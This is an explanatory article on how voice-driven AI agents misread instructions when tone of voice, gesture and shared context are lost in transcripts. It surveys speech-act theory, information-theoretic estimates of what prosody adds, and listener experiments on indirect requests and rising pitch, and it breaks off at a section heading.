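# How AI agents misread instructions when tone of voice and gesture are lost

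## What is a spoken instruction made of, and how can it be misread?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as deleting files, moving money or booking appointments. Many people now instruct these agents by speaking. A spoken instruction has words and prosody, which is the pitch, timing, loudness, stress and voice quality with which the speaker says them. It often comes with a co-speech gesture, a movement of the hand, head or body that is part of the utterance, such as pointing. It is also spoken in a situation that the speaker and listener usually share. Many agents receive only a transcript of the words. An instruction misreading occurs when an agent acts on an interpretation the user did not intend, even if every word in the transcript is correct.

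Someone clearing out a folder with an agent's help points at a file on the screen and says, "You want to delete that one." If the pitch falls at the end, this is probably an instruction, since "you want to" often means "you should" in casual English. If it rises, the speaker is probably asking whether the agent really means to delete the file, and wants an answer before anything happens to it. Stress on "delete" corrects an agent that was about to archive the file, while stress on "that" corrects one that had picked the wrong file. The speaker identifies the file by pointing, since the words can't identify it on their own. "That one" is an example of deixis, the use of words such as "this", "there" or "now" whose reference depends on the situation in which they are spoken.

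Written down, all of these are the same six words, except perhaps for a question mark, and a wrong guess about which one was meant would lose somebody a file. None of the cues has a fixed meaning (people often ask questions with falling pitch), and experiments have to establish how well listeners read them.

### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished what a sign means in general from what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and noted that the two may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "Could you close the door?" The sentence is a question about whether the listener can close the door, but the speaker means it as a request. A listener who answers "Yes" and stays seated has understood the sentence but not the request.

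On Grice's account, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to have some effect on the listener, and intend it to have that effect because the listener recognises the intention. Grice gives the example of trying to get a greedy man out of his room. If Grice threw a pound note out of the window, the man would run after it whether or not he guessed why it was thrown, so the throw means nothing in this sense. If Grice pointed to the door instead and the man left, it would be because he saw what Grice wanted, and Grice is willing to count the pointing as a meaningful utterance. This matters for agents because it makes the pointing part of the instruction, and sometimes all of it.

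Listeners can't see intentions, so, as Grice describes it, they assume speakers intend what their words normally convey unless there is good reason to think otherwise. When in doubt, they look to the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. An agent that follows this rule with only a transcript should do well on plain instructions. But the reason to depart from the normal meaning is often in the speaker's voice or gestures. (Grice does not discuss tone of voice here, but this is a small extension of his point.) Someone who hears a flat, drawn-out "great idea" has grounds to doubt that the speaker thinks it is one, but someone who only reads the words can follow the same rule and conclude that the speaker approves.

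Speaker and listener also have to share the context. Psychologists call this common ground, meaning what both take to be known and take each other to know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of a man who says "my dogs" to mean his feet, which works only if he and his listener both believe he is referring to his feet. Much common ground comes from what both people can see. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, point out that people standing at the side of a road can say "those Toyotas" without gesturing. An agent that can't see the road lacks something the speaker is relying on, and the speaker may not realise it.

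### What the words are doing

An utterance has a content, and the speaker also does something by saying it, such as ordering, asking, asserting or warning. Philosophers call this a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the distinction with three sentences, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three concern the door's being shut, but they differ in what the speaker does with that content, which philosophers call the force of the utterance. Grammar shows the force in these examples, but it doesn't always. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and someone who understands the words may still have to ask which.

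In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin lists six devices, besides the formula "I order you to", that speakers use to show which act they are performing: grammatical mood; tone of voice, cadence and emphasis; adverbs; connecting words such as "therefore"; gestures that accompany the words; and the circumstances. A transcript keeps the mood, adverbs and connecting words but loses the tone and gestures. The agent has only the circumstances that somebody has put into words or that its software supplies. Austin gives the example of "It's going to charge", which can be spoken as a warning, a question or a protest. He printed the protest with both an exclamation mark and a question mark, and found the result "very jejune".

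Writers add words such as "without fail" or "if you like" to show how firmly they mean an instruction. Speakers often convey this with their voice and may see no reason to repeat it in words. Still, Austin complained that all these devices, including tone and gesture, are vague and that a speaker cannot be sure they will be understood. So even an agent with perfect hearing would find some instructions unclear, just as a colleague would.

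Indirect requests can be hard to identify because they are made in another form, as when a speaker says "My office is really hot" to mean "Turn on the air conditioning". Searle's *Expression and Meaning* gives the example "I want you to do it", a statement made chiefly in order to make a request. Yet not every remark that reveals a wish is a request. If a friend asks whether you intend to quit smoking, the friend probably hopes that you will, but *Speech Acts* argues that expressing this hope falls short of suggesting that you quit. To make a request, a speaker has to intend one and make that intention discernible. Some philosophers doubt that indirect speech acts exist at all; on their view, the listener merely picks up evidence of what the speaker wants. The dispute has practical consequences when the listener is an AI agent that can change the thermostat. If the agent treats every complaint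 about the heat as an order, it will misread people who are only complaining.

### Cascades and speech LLMs

Engineers have two basic ways of connecting a voice to an agent. In one, called a cascade, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the speech into text, and a text model works from that transcript alone. For example, dictation in Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, transcribes what the user says into the box where they would otherwise type.

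A speech LLM is a large language model that receives an encoding of the audio, not only a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes the promise of such models as access to the prosody, emotion and emphasis that raw audio contains and a transcript cannot provide. A given model may not use these cues, even though it receives the audio.

A product's name doesn't reliably show which design it uses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes a single model that interprets the audio and chooses the action, a chained pipeline that passes text from stage to stage, and a live voice model that hands the reasoning to a separate backend. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) classifies products by what reaches the model that picks the action. If that model gets a transcript, the product is a cascade, whatever its interface is called. Neither a cascade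 nor a model that receives the audio directly can tell where the user is pointing if sound is its only input.

### Five kinds of misreading

The errors that can follow are of five kinds, though a single utterance can fall victim to more than one.

In a *wrong speech act*, the agent mistakes what the speaker is doing, typically by taking a question for an order. For example, the user says "You want to delete that one?" to check the plan, and the agent deletes the file. An agent could also make the opposite error and treat "Can you cancel my nine o'clock?" as a question about its abilities. That error should be rarer, because this form is so conventional that the words alone are nearly enough to identify a request, and a "please" at the end removes any remaining doubt. Sentences like "You want to delete that one" are harder to interpret, because the words give only weak evidence of whether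 the speaker is asking or ordering.

*Wrong polarity* means that the agent thinks the speaker is for something they are against, or the reverse. Sarcasm is the usual cause. Mangla's benchmark, which mostly uses synthetic voices, includes a bank customer who responds sarcastically to an offer with "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing." The correct action is to record a refusal, but the words alone suggest starting the enrolment. The transcript is more directly misleading here than in the other four kinds, because an agent with no other evidence has every reason to be confident.

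A *wrong referent* error occurs when the agent performs the requested action on the wrong object. Suppose the user has been talking about the second file in a list, then points at the fourth and says "delete that one". The transcript omits the gesture, so the nearest candidate for "that one" is the second file. The sentence looks normal and complete, so the agent has little reason to ask which file the user meant.

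*Wrong contrast or scope* covers mistakes about which part of an instruction the speaker is emphasizing and which words a modifier applies to. In "Only send Priya the summary", stress on "Priya" means that nobody else should get it. Stress on "summary" means that Priya should get nothing else, but other people may receive anything. In "Delete the old logs and backups", a speaker who runs the last three words together probably wants old logs and old backups deleted. A speaker who pauses after "logs" may be asking for all the backups to be deleted, including last night's. The transcript doesn't show whether there was a pause, so the agent should check before deleting all the backups.

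The last kind, a *wrong degree of commitment*, is a mistake about how firmly the speaker means something. For example, an agent asks whether to send a contract, the user answers with a slow, doubtful "okay", and the agent sends it. Speech-act theory allows for such differences in strength. Requesting and insisting both aim to get someone to do something, but insisting is stronger. Clark and Brennan describe how listeners say "uh huh" or "yeah" to show that they are following, without claiming the floor. "Okay" can be used the same way. If the user meant it that way, they agreed to nothing, and the agent has also made a wrong speech act error. Rising pitch can also mark doubt about a description. One of Clark and Brennan's speakers, trying to identify an abstract figure, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and the question intonation invited the partner to say whether that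 was good enough. Without the intonation, the description seems confident.

### Misreading and mishearing

All five can happen even when the transcript is perfect. Mishearing is a different failure, in which the system gets the words wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a test with background noise in which the recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the cascade then chose the wrong object and the wrong action. Speech LLMs also get words wrong. In the same comparison, one correctly identified the type of task the user wanted but put "rock" where the user had said "rap".

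Clark and Krych place the two failures at different levels of listening. The listener has to attend to the speaker's voice, then identify the words, then understand what the speaker means by them, and then consider how to respond. Their example is a question about whether someone was there when "they erected the new signs". A listener who missed the verb might ask, "Did what to the new signs?" The actual listener asked, "Which new signs?" because she had identified all the words but did not know what he was referring to. Since a listener can identify every word and still misunderstand the speaker, a low rate of transcription errors is a poor measure of how often an agent misreads people. Clark and Brennan's clearest example comes from the Marx Brothers. Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico, who has heard every word, asks where he should meet him.

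The two failures need different remedies. A better recogniser or a quieter room helps with "Feet down" but not with sarcasm. However, the resulting behaviour can look the same. Billa remarks that one dropped negation can flip the sentiment of a sentence, so an agent that does the opposite of what its user wanted may have missed either a tone of voice or the word "not". Someone has to check the transcript against the recording to find out which.

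Even then, some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a user says "um... okay" and the recogniser writes "okay". Strictly speaking, this is a mishearing, because the transcript omits a sound the speaker made. Most people who read the transcript would call it clean, though it has lost the hesitation that should have stopped the agent. Mangla found that the recogniser in his words-only pipeline dropped all the fillers and repetitions that callers had added to the script.

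## How much meaning does the voice add to the words?

How much the voice adds depends on what the listener wants to know and how much of that the words already convey. In "Can you cancel my nine o'clock?", the words identify the appointment and make it almost certain that the speaker is making a request, while the voice might show that the speaker is annoyed. Because an utterance conveys several things at once, no single percentage can describe what the voice adds. Researchers can measure it once they pick one thing to ask about, such as whether an utterance is sarcastic. Popular books and training courses give percentages without specifying one.

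### The 7-38-55 claim

The best-known figure is that communication is 7% words, 38% tone of voice and 55% facial expression, which people often shorten to "93% nonverbal". It comes from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian and colleagues published in 1967, both about how listeners judge whether a speaker likes someone.

A short university handout, *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, describes two experiments. In the first, two speakers recorded nine single words: three positive ("honey", "thanks", "dear"), three neutral ("maybe", "really", "oh") and three negative ("don't", "brute", "terrible"). They said each word in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone, so the word and the tone disagreed in most recordings. Listeners who were free to use both relied mainly on the tone. In the second experiment, listeners heard only the word "maybe", spoken in the three tones,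 while looking at photographs of positive, neutral or negative faces. The face influenced them more than the tone did.

Lapakko (2007) points out in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal* that neither experiment compared words, voice and face together. The participants in the second were 37 female psychology students. The three percentages appear in the last paragraph of the second paper, as weights in a sum that combines the two sets of results. They describe how strongly each channel affected a rating of liking. The second experiment used only one word, so the words couldn't explain any differences in listeners' ratings.

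Mehrabian has tried to correct the popular reading. On the web page for his book *Silent Messages*, he restricts the equation to people talking about their feelings or attitudes. In correspondence with Lapakko, he gave the example of telling somebody that an eraser is in the second right-hand drawer of the desk in his third-floor office. No tone of voice could convey which drawer, and most instructions to an agent are like this. A user who asks it to archive the March invoices wants the same invoices archived whether they sound warm or cold. A sarcastic instruction is closer to what Mehrabian tested, because the tone contradicts the words, but even then the nine isolated words he used are a poor basis for a percentage.

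Some textbooks give a more cautious estimate, that 60 to 65% of meaning is nonverbal. Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, traced this to Ray Birdwhistell, a pioneer in the study of body movement. Birdwhistell wrote in 1970 that words carry perhaps 30 to 35% of a conversation, but he called this his "present guess" in "pseudostatistics", and Dori-Hacohen thinks he was probably joking. Dori-Hacohen also suggests imagining a talk in a language you don't know and asking whether you would follow 65% of it.

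### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much the sound of a sentence reveals about one feature at a time, beyond what the words reveal. The features were sarcasm, emotion, and whether the sentence is a question.

The method starts from entropy, which is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone has read or heard the sentence. If the feature Y can take values y with probabilities p(y), its entropy in bits is

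H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If half of all sentences are sarcastic, hearing from the voice whether a sentence is sarcastic gives the listener 1 bit of information, the same as learning the result of a coin toss. If one sentence in twenty is sarcastic, it gives only about 0.29 bits on average, because "not sarcastic" is nearly always the right guess.

Next, somebody observes X, which could be the transcript or the recording. The uncertainty that remains, on average, is H(Y|X). Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty:

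MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero if X reveals nothing about the feature, and equals H(Y) if X always settles the matter.

H(Y) is easy to estimate by counting labels, but H(Y|X) is harder because hardly any sentence appears twice. The researchers estimated it by training a classifier that takes a sentence and gives a probability for each label. For each sentence it had not seen in training, they took the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.32 bits, 0.5 scores 1 bit, and 0.1 scores 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes raise the average most. This average is the classifier's loss, and it serves as the estimate of H(Y|X). A mediocre classifier has a higher loss than an ideal one, which makes X look less informative than it is, so Yadavalli and colleagues trained many classifiers and kept the one with the lowest loss.

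The last step is a subtraction. A recording contains the words as well as the voice, so the figure for the audio (A) already includes what the text (T) reveals. Taking the text away leaves what only the sound provides:

MI(Y; A|T) = MI(Y; A) − MI(Y; T)

Strictly, this remainder covers everything in the audio except the words. Yadavalli and colleagues treat it as the contribution of prosody because most of the rest is background noise, accent and the speaker's identity, which they consider irrelevant. They acknowledge that it may also include laughter and filler words. With a model that took in only prosody, they could have measured its contribution more directly, but they had no such model.

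The assumption looks weakest for sarcasm, because those recordings come from television sitcoms. Sitcoms have small casts, so if some characters are sarcastic more often than others, a classifier can do better than chance just by recognising who is speaking. Audience laughter on the soundtrack could also help. Neither cue would help an agent talking to one user at home.

### Results for sarcasm, emotion and questions

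The sarcasm data consist of 690 utterances, half of them sarcastic. The emotion data are podcast recordings in which each utterance has one of ten emotion labels. For the question task, the researchers took about 19,000 sentences from the same podcasts, roughly half of them questions. They removed full stops, commas and question marks from the transcripts so that the text classifier couldn't identify questions by their question marks.

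The text classifiers were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in four sizes. The audio classifiers used wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on sound alone, and the audio encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper. Classifiers that received both text and audio did no better than the best audio-only ones.

| Feature | Initial uncertainty (bits) | Removed by audio | Removed by text | Added by the voice |
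|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 | 0.22 | about 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | about 2.3 to 2.6 | about 0.5 | at most about 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Question or not | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 0.27 | 0.38 |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the figures in the right-hand column, and several of the other entries follow by arithmetic. Audio removes 22% of the uncertainty about sarcasm, or 0.22 bits out of 1. The voice accounts for 0.20 of those bits, which leaves about 0.02 for the text. For questions, audio removes 2.4 times as much uncertainty as text, a difference of 0.38 bits. If text removes t bits, then 2.4t − t = 0.38, so t is about 0.27 and audio removes about 0.65. For emotion, audio removes more than ten times as much uncertainty as text, so it must remove between 0.46 and 0.51 bits. That is 20% of the total, so the total is between 2.3 and 2.6 bits.

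Measured in bits, the voice adds nearly twice as much information about questions as about sarcasm, and the uncertainty about each starts at about 1 bit. Yadavalli and colleagues emphasise the ratios instead, and conclude that the voice adds comparatively little about questions because English grammar already marks most of them ("Are you coming?" is a question on paper too). The ratio for sarcasm is so large mainly because the text reveals next to nothing about it. For an agent that has to work out whether "You want to delete that one" is a question or an order, the number of bits matters more than the ratio.

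These figures can be expressed as degrees of confidence. With text, the uncertainty left about whether a sentence is sarcastic is 0.98 bits, the same as for someone who is always 58% sure of their answer and is right 58% of the time. With audio, the equivalent confidence is 77%. For questions, it is 80% with text and 93% with audio. These percentages are not the accuracy scores of real classifiers, which are surer of some sentences than of others. Even with the recording, most of the uncertainty about sarcasm remains.

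### What could shrink the gap

Every classifier was given only a single sentence, which is probably the most important limitation for agents. "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic, but a reader would have little doubt if it followed "They've lost our booking again." Yadavalli and colleagues expect wider context to make the text much more informative about sarcasm and emotion, and earlier work on the same sitcom recordings found that the previous utterance helps. So an agent twenty turns into a conversation probably loses less than 0.20 bits about sarcasm when it loses the voice. The single-sentence figures fit better when there is no history, such as at the start of a customer's call to an automated phone line.

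The use of GPT-2 is another reason to doubt that the words contain only 0.02 bits of information. One of Yadavalli and colleagues' own examples, "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!", is obviously sarcastic to a reader who knows what garbage smells like. Current language models encode far more knowledge about the world than GPT-2 and would presumably catch more sentences of this sort. The larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than the small ones, but the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's models. The text classifier was also trained on just 690 sarcasm examples.

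Better audio models would raise the other estimate in the subtraction, though. Both estimates are probably too low, by unknown amounts, so the difference between them could be wrong in either direction. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) probably understates how much information about sentence structure prosody adds to the words. The researchers trained their prosody encoder from scratch and warn that it may represent prosody poorly.

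Using a data set in which half the lines are sarcastic affects the size of the numbers more than the ratio between them. Real conversations contain much less sarcasm. If one sentence in twenty is sarcastic, there are only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether a given sentence is sarcastic, so the voice would have to remove over two-thirds of that uncertainty to add 0.20 bits.

The sarcastic lines also come from actors, who must make the sarcasm clear to an audience and may overdo it. A user muttering at a laptop probably gives a classifier weaker cues. This objection doesn't apply to the other two features, since podcast speech is much closer to ordinary talk.

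The punctuation in the transcripts determined which sentences were labelled as questions, so a spoken question transcribed with a full stop counted as a statement. This may have made the words look more informative than they are, because questions are easiest to miss when their wording doesn't mark them. However, an agent given a punctuated transcript could lose less than 0.38 bits, because a speech recogniser that detects rising pitch and writes a question mark preserves some of the information in the voice.

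The voice may add more or less meaning in other languages than it does in English. Mandarin speakers can mark a yes-or-no question with the particle "ma", which also appears in writing, but Mandarin also uses pitch to tell words apart. Yadavalli and colleagues studied only English and warn that their figures may not apply to other languages.

This suggests that the gap for sarcasm is the most likely to shrink with better text models and more context. The gap for questions should shrink less, because a sentence such as "You're leaving already" has the same wording whether it is a statement or a question. Even a better model couldn't tell which was meant from the words alone, though the surrounding conversation may help.

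### How well the words predict the voice

The loss would matter less if a reader could work out from the words how a sentence sounded. In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured how far this is possible, using 585 hours of English audiobooks. They extracted each word's loudness, duration and pitch, the length of any pause after it, and its prominence, a combined measure of how much it stands out. They then had language models predict these features from the word alone, from the word and everything before it, or from the whole passage.

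Wolf and colleagues found that the words were informative about every feature. They measured the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The word alone provided 0.21 nats about how much it stood out from the three words before it, and the whole passage provided 0.48. For duration the figures were about 0.50 and 0.74, and for loudness about 0.07 and 0.30. The figure for pitch was far higher, at about 11 nats. They attribute this to describing each pitch curve with eight numbers instead of one, but they also say they have no good sense of the errors in their estimates, so it seems unwise to rely much on the pitch figure.

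Such results can't be expressed as a percentage of prosody that is redundant, because the entropy of a continuous quantity such as duration has no natural zero and can be negative. Wolf and colleagues' estimate for duration, for example, is −0.92 nats. The results also don't show what the unpredictable part of the voice reflects, which might be sarcasm or the narrator running out of breath. Yadavalli and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, designed their method to address this question.

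Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, used the same audiobooks to test which surrounding words help predict how a word is spoken. They varied the context from zero to nine words on each side and removed the punctuation. For most features of the voice, predictions kept improving until the model had three to eight of the preceding words, but only one or two of the following words helped. Duration and pauses depended more on the following words. Regev and colleagues suggest that the voice repeats information from several words back, which a listener may already be forgetting. If so, the repetition helps people, but a language model probably doesn't need it because it still has access to the earlier words.

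Neither study is a good guide to how much of a spoken instruction the text preserves. Authors write books to make sense without a voice, as Regev and colleagues note, so redundancy may be higher in audiobooks than in spontaneous speech. Someone talking to an agent hasn't chosen their words that way. Both studies also measured pitch around the stressed syllable of each word. According to both papers, this can miss the rise or fall at the end of a phrase, which is the cue that matters for "You want to delete that one".

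### Rare utterances and low averages

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when the voice is decisive in a few cases. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 utterances, half of them orders and half questions, and must tell them apart. In 990 of them, the wording makes the difference clear, as in "Delete the draft" or "Which draft is newer?" The other ten are all "You want to delete that one", spoken five times as an order and five times as a question, and only the pitch distinguishes them.

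The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty per utterance. Of 1,000 utterances, the transcript removes all of that uncertainty in 990 and none of it in the other ten, so the voice can add at most 10/1,000, or 0.01 bits, per utterance on average. This makes the task text-sufficient, meaning that the audio adds almost nothing to the transcript. Yet an agent that works from the transcript and treats all ten unclear utterances as orders will delete five files whose owners were only asking.

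The same average can also come from very different situations. The 0.22 bits that audio provides about sarcasm could mean that the voice shows for certain whether a sentence is sarcastic in 22 cases out of 100 and gives no information in the other 78. It could also mean that the voice gives a faint hint in every sentence, enough to make a listener 77% sure. In the first case, an agent could act on the clear sentences and ask about the rest. In the second, it would have to ask every time or accept being wrong in almost a quarter of cases.

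Bits don't measure consequences either. A caller's voice may provide half a bit about their mood when they ask for their bank balance, but the agent should read out the same balance whatever the mood. In the invented example, a fiftieth of that amount determines what happens to five files. A test of whether an agent needs the voice should therefore use utterances whose words leave the right action unclear, and count how often the agent gets those wrong.

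## Can listeners hear a request, a question or a contrast?

Psychologists have run tests of this sort on people. They choose a sentence whose words allow two readings, ask someone to say it with one reading in mind, and count how often a listener picks the right one. If listeners can't tell, an agent that works from a transcript is missing less than it might seem. (It could still be missing something, because software can measure a recording more finely than the ear does.)

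### Indirect requests

People often ask for things indirectly. *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests* (Trott, Reed and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 46% and 79% of requests in studies of natural American conversation were indirect, and that people make indirect requests even to robots. The researchers chose twelve sentences that can each serve as an indirect request. Six were questions such as "Can you open that window?" and six were remarks such as "My soup is cold".

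In a first test of the words alone, seventy-eight people read the sentences and decided whether each was a request. They said yes to 91% of the "Can you" questions and 16% of the remarks. Readers therefore strongly expect a "Can you" question to be a request and a remark not to be one, and they misread the speaker who means otherwise.

Next, 18 students with no voice training recorded every sentence twice, once as a request and once as a question or statement, for a total of 432 recordings. They could repeat a sentence until they were happy with it. Another 81 people then judged whether the speaker in each recording was making a request. Each listener heard 108 recordings by nine of the speakers, either all "Can you" questions or all remarks.

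The listeners were right about 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 58% of the requests as requests, but they also heard a request in 48% of the recordings where the speaker meant something else. The difference is small but statistically significant. The wording affected their answers more. They heard 69% of the "Can you" questions as requests and 39% of the remarks, though half of each were requests.

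People probably misunderstand fewer than 45% of the indirect requests they hear in daily life. The speakers in the study recorded each sentence equally often in both senses, so anyone who went by the wording alone would have scored exactly 50%. In daily life the wording is a much better guide, since most people who say "Can you open that window?" want it open. Trott and colleagues presume that listeners do better outside the laboratory, where they can also use gestures and the situation.

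How useful such a faint cue is depends on what the listener already expects. If nine in ten "Can you" questions to an agent are requests, the odds of a request are 9 to 1. The listeners in the experiment answered "not a request" for 42% of the requests and 52% of the other utterances. An agent that hears the difference equally well and gives the same answer should therefore multiply its odds by 42/52, which lowers them to about 7.3 to 1. The utterance is still 88% likely to be a request, so the agent should act as it would have without the audio.

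The recordings contained more information than the listeners used. Trott and colleagues measured seven features of each recording's pitch, loudness and duration. They trained a simple statistical classifier on 431 recordings, then used it to predict the speaker's intention in the one left out. Repeating this for every recording gave an accuracy of 65%. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the listeners had neither examples nor feedback. But averaging measurements over a whole sentence hides what the speaker did on one word, so higher accuracy may be possible with more detailed measurements.

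The features also didn't form a single "requesting tone of voice". The "Can you" questions lasted longer when speakers meant them as real questions, but the remarks lasted longer when speakers meant them as requests. Trott and colleagues suggest that people may stretch part of a sentence to signal the less expected meaning. If so, a system has to work out what the words would normally mean before it can interpret how long they took to say.

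Trott, Reed and colleagues made the task easier in an earlier experiment, *Prosodic cues signal the intent of potential indirect requests* (2019). They played both versions of a sentence, by the same speaker, one after the other. Listeners picked out the request more often than chance, and a classifier reached 74% accuracy. An agent can't make this comparison because it receives only one version of an instruction.

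### The same experiment in French

Ruytenbeek, Bergen and Trott (2022), in *Prosody and speech act interpretation*, repeated the test with 14 French speakers and 80 listeners. The listeners were right 61% of the time and the classifier 76%, both somewhat better than in English. One possible reason is that the French speakers were given a situation to imagine. For the question about opening a window, a friend had broken his arm and might not be able to open it. For the request, the room was too warm. The American students had no such situation, which may have made it harder for them to sound as if they wanted the window open. The studies also differ in language and recording conditions, so this is only a guess.

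A larger French study produced a weaker result. In *Do prosodic cues convey intent directly or through contrastive marking?*, Ruytenbeek and Trott (2025) used only sentences that could be either requests or yes-or-no questions. Some had the verb "peux", as in "Tu peux fermer la fenêtre ?" ("Can you close the window?"), and some did not, as in "Tu fermes la fenêtre ?" ("Are you closing the window?"). Half of each kind began with "est-ce que", which introduces a question. The 280 listeners correctly identified what the speaker meant 54% of the time. They heard a request in 89% of the sentences with "peux" and 40% of those without it, a difference of 49 percentage points. They heard a request only 8 points more often when the speaker meant one than when the speaker meant a question.

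The voice did not help most where the words helped least. Without "peux" or "est-ce que", the wording was close to evenly balanced, and 56% of written judgments were "request". Yet the classifier scored 49.7%, about chance, on the sentences without "peux", and 66.5% on those with it. A rise in pitch over the sentence was the only cue that affected listeners in the same way whatever the wording, and the larger the rise, the less likely they were to hear a request. The effects of average pitch and duration depended on the construction, much as the effect of duration did in English.

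Individuals varied widely. Listeners' scores ranged from 35% to 85%, and the easiest speaker to interpret was understood just under 60% of the time. An agent that learned one user's habits might therefore do better than these averages, but none of the experiments tested that.

### Why single words were easier

*Prosody conveys speaker's intentions* (Hellbernd and Sammler, 2016) reported a far better result, and people often cite it as evidence that listeners can hear what a speaker is doing. Four German-speaking voice coaches said the words "Bier" (beer) and "Bar" (bar), and the invented words "Diem" and "Dahm", as a criticism, a doubt, a suggestion, a warning, a wish, or simply to name the thing. Ten listeners chose the right speech act for 82% of the real words, and ten others did so for 73% of the invented ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

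| Experiment | Speakers | Material | Options | Listeners correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellbernd and Sammler, real words | 4 voice coaches | single German words | 6 | 82% | 92% |
| Hellbernd and Sammler, invented words | the same 4 | single syllables | 6 | 73% | 93% |
| Ruytenbeek and colleagues | 14 untrained | French sentences | 2 | 61% | 76% |
| Trott and colleagues | 18 untrained | English sentences | 2 | 55% | 65% |
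| Ruytenbeek and Trott | 8 untrained | French questions | 2 | 54% | 58% |

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, Hellbernd and Sammler's listeners scored 78 with real words, and Trott and colleagues' listeners scored 10. The number of options can't explain this gap, because Hellbernd and Sammler's listeners had the harder task of choosing among six.

Much of the difference must come from the recordings, since the classifiers show a similar gap. The coaches were used to making themselves understood by voice. Before each set of recordings they read a short scene, and they could start with a sentence of their own, then cut it down to the one word. They also recorded each item until there were eight good versions. This probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because it would usually have trained on seven other recordings of the same person saying the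 same word in the same way.

The choice of speech acts also matters. Listeners rated the warnings as negative and excited and the wishes as positive and calm, so the speaker's mood was one clue. It wasn't the only clue, because when Hellbernd and Sammler controlled for these ratings, the acoustic features still predicted how listeners judged every speech act, although less well for warnings and naming. But the six speech acts did not include requests, and someone who wants a window open probably sounds much like someone asking whether you can open it.

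Length is another likely cause. With a single word, a listener has only the voice to go on. In a sentence, the wording also suggests an answer, and the speaker's pitch and timing also have to show which words matter and where the phrases end. The listeners in Leipzig also had more practice with each voice, since they heard 96 recordings by one coach before moving on to the next, while those in the English experiment heard 12 by each student. Neither group of listeners had any context, so context can only have made a difference by changing how the speakers spoke.

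No experiment has varied these things one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. But a person telling an agent to move a meeting speaks in whole sentences and has probably never trained their voice, so the lower figures are the better guide. The higher figures may not apply to other languages. *Recognizing social communicative intentions in the voice* (2025) compared how German and Chinese listeners judged six intentions spoken in both languages. Each group used strategies from its own language that were partly inadequate for the other.

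### Statements that rise

"You deleted the files?" has the word order of a statement, but a speaker who ends it with rising pitch is normally asking a question. Linguists call this a rising declarative. As Sostarics and Cole (2023) summarise the research, listeners take a sentence with this word order as an assertion if the pitch falls and as a yes-or-no question if it rises. Even preschool children understand that a declarative can be used to ask a question, according to *The effect of intonation on the illocutionary force of declaratives in child language*.

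The linguist Goodhue describes a rising declarative, such as "You deleted the files?", as a biased question, one that needs some evidence in the situation for what the sentence states. A user who has just found an empty folder might ask this, but a user with no reason to suspect anything would find it an odd alternative to "Did you delete the files?" An agent that misses the rising tone therefore misses both the question and a sign that the user has noticed something and may be alarmed.

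Rising pitch does not always signal a question. Sostarics and Cole describe a proposal that listeners hear a steep rise as a question and a shallow one as an assertion. Sostarics (2025) treats it as an open question whether these are two distinct tunes or one tune that speakers stretch to different degrees. If they are distinct, there should be a boundary between them for a detector to find. Otherwise, the detector can at best report how likely it is that the speaker is asking a question.

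*Prosodic Encoding of Speaker Attitudes* (Heim, 2020) reports two experiments in which Canadian English speakers listened to statements that ended with a rise in pitch. The rises varied in size and duration. Listeners rated how confident the speaker sounded and how much the speaker expected a response, and both ratings varied with the shape of the rise. So the pitch at the end of a sentence can convey how firmly the speaker means it, as well as whether they are asking.

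Sandberg (2022) tested imperatives, which are closer to what people say to agents. Rising pitch marked suggestions and falling pitch marked commands, just as they mark questions and assertions in declaratives. The size of the pitch movement also mattered, but only when the tune was unusual for that type of sentence. A user who says "Archive the thread" with rising pitch may therefore be making a suggestion. A transcript leaves out the pitch, so the sentence reads as an order, and its grammar gives an agent no reason to check.

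These experiments measured how listeners' judgments shift with pitch, not how often listeners correctly interpret an ordinary speaker, so the results can't be compared directly with the 55% for indirect requests. But they are consistent with Yadavalli and colleagues' finding that audio removes much more of the uncertainty about questions than text does.

Whether a rise in pitch signals a question depends partly on the speaker's accent. Some English speakers regularly end statements with a rise, a habit known as uptalk. In *Uptalk interpretation as a function of listening experience*, Asano (2020) asks whether people who aren't used to uptalk mistake these statements for questions. In Belfast, ordinary statements also rise, and listeners seem to tell them from questions by how high and how far the pitch climbs. An agent that treated every rise as a question would keep asking these speakers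 to confirm things they had already told it.

### Pauses that show what belongs together

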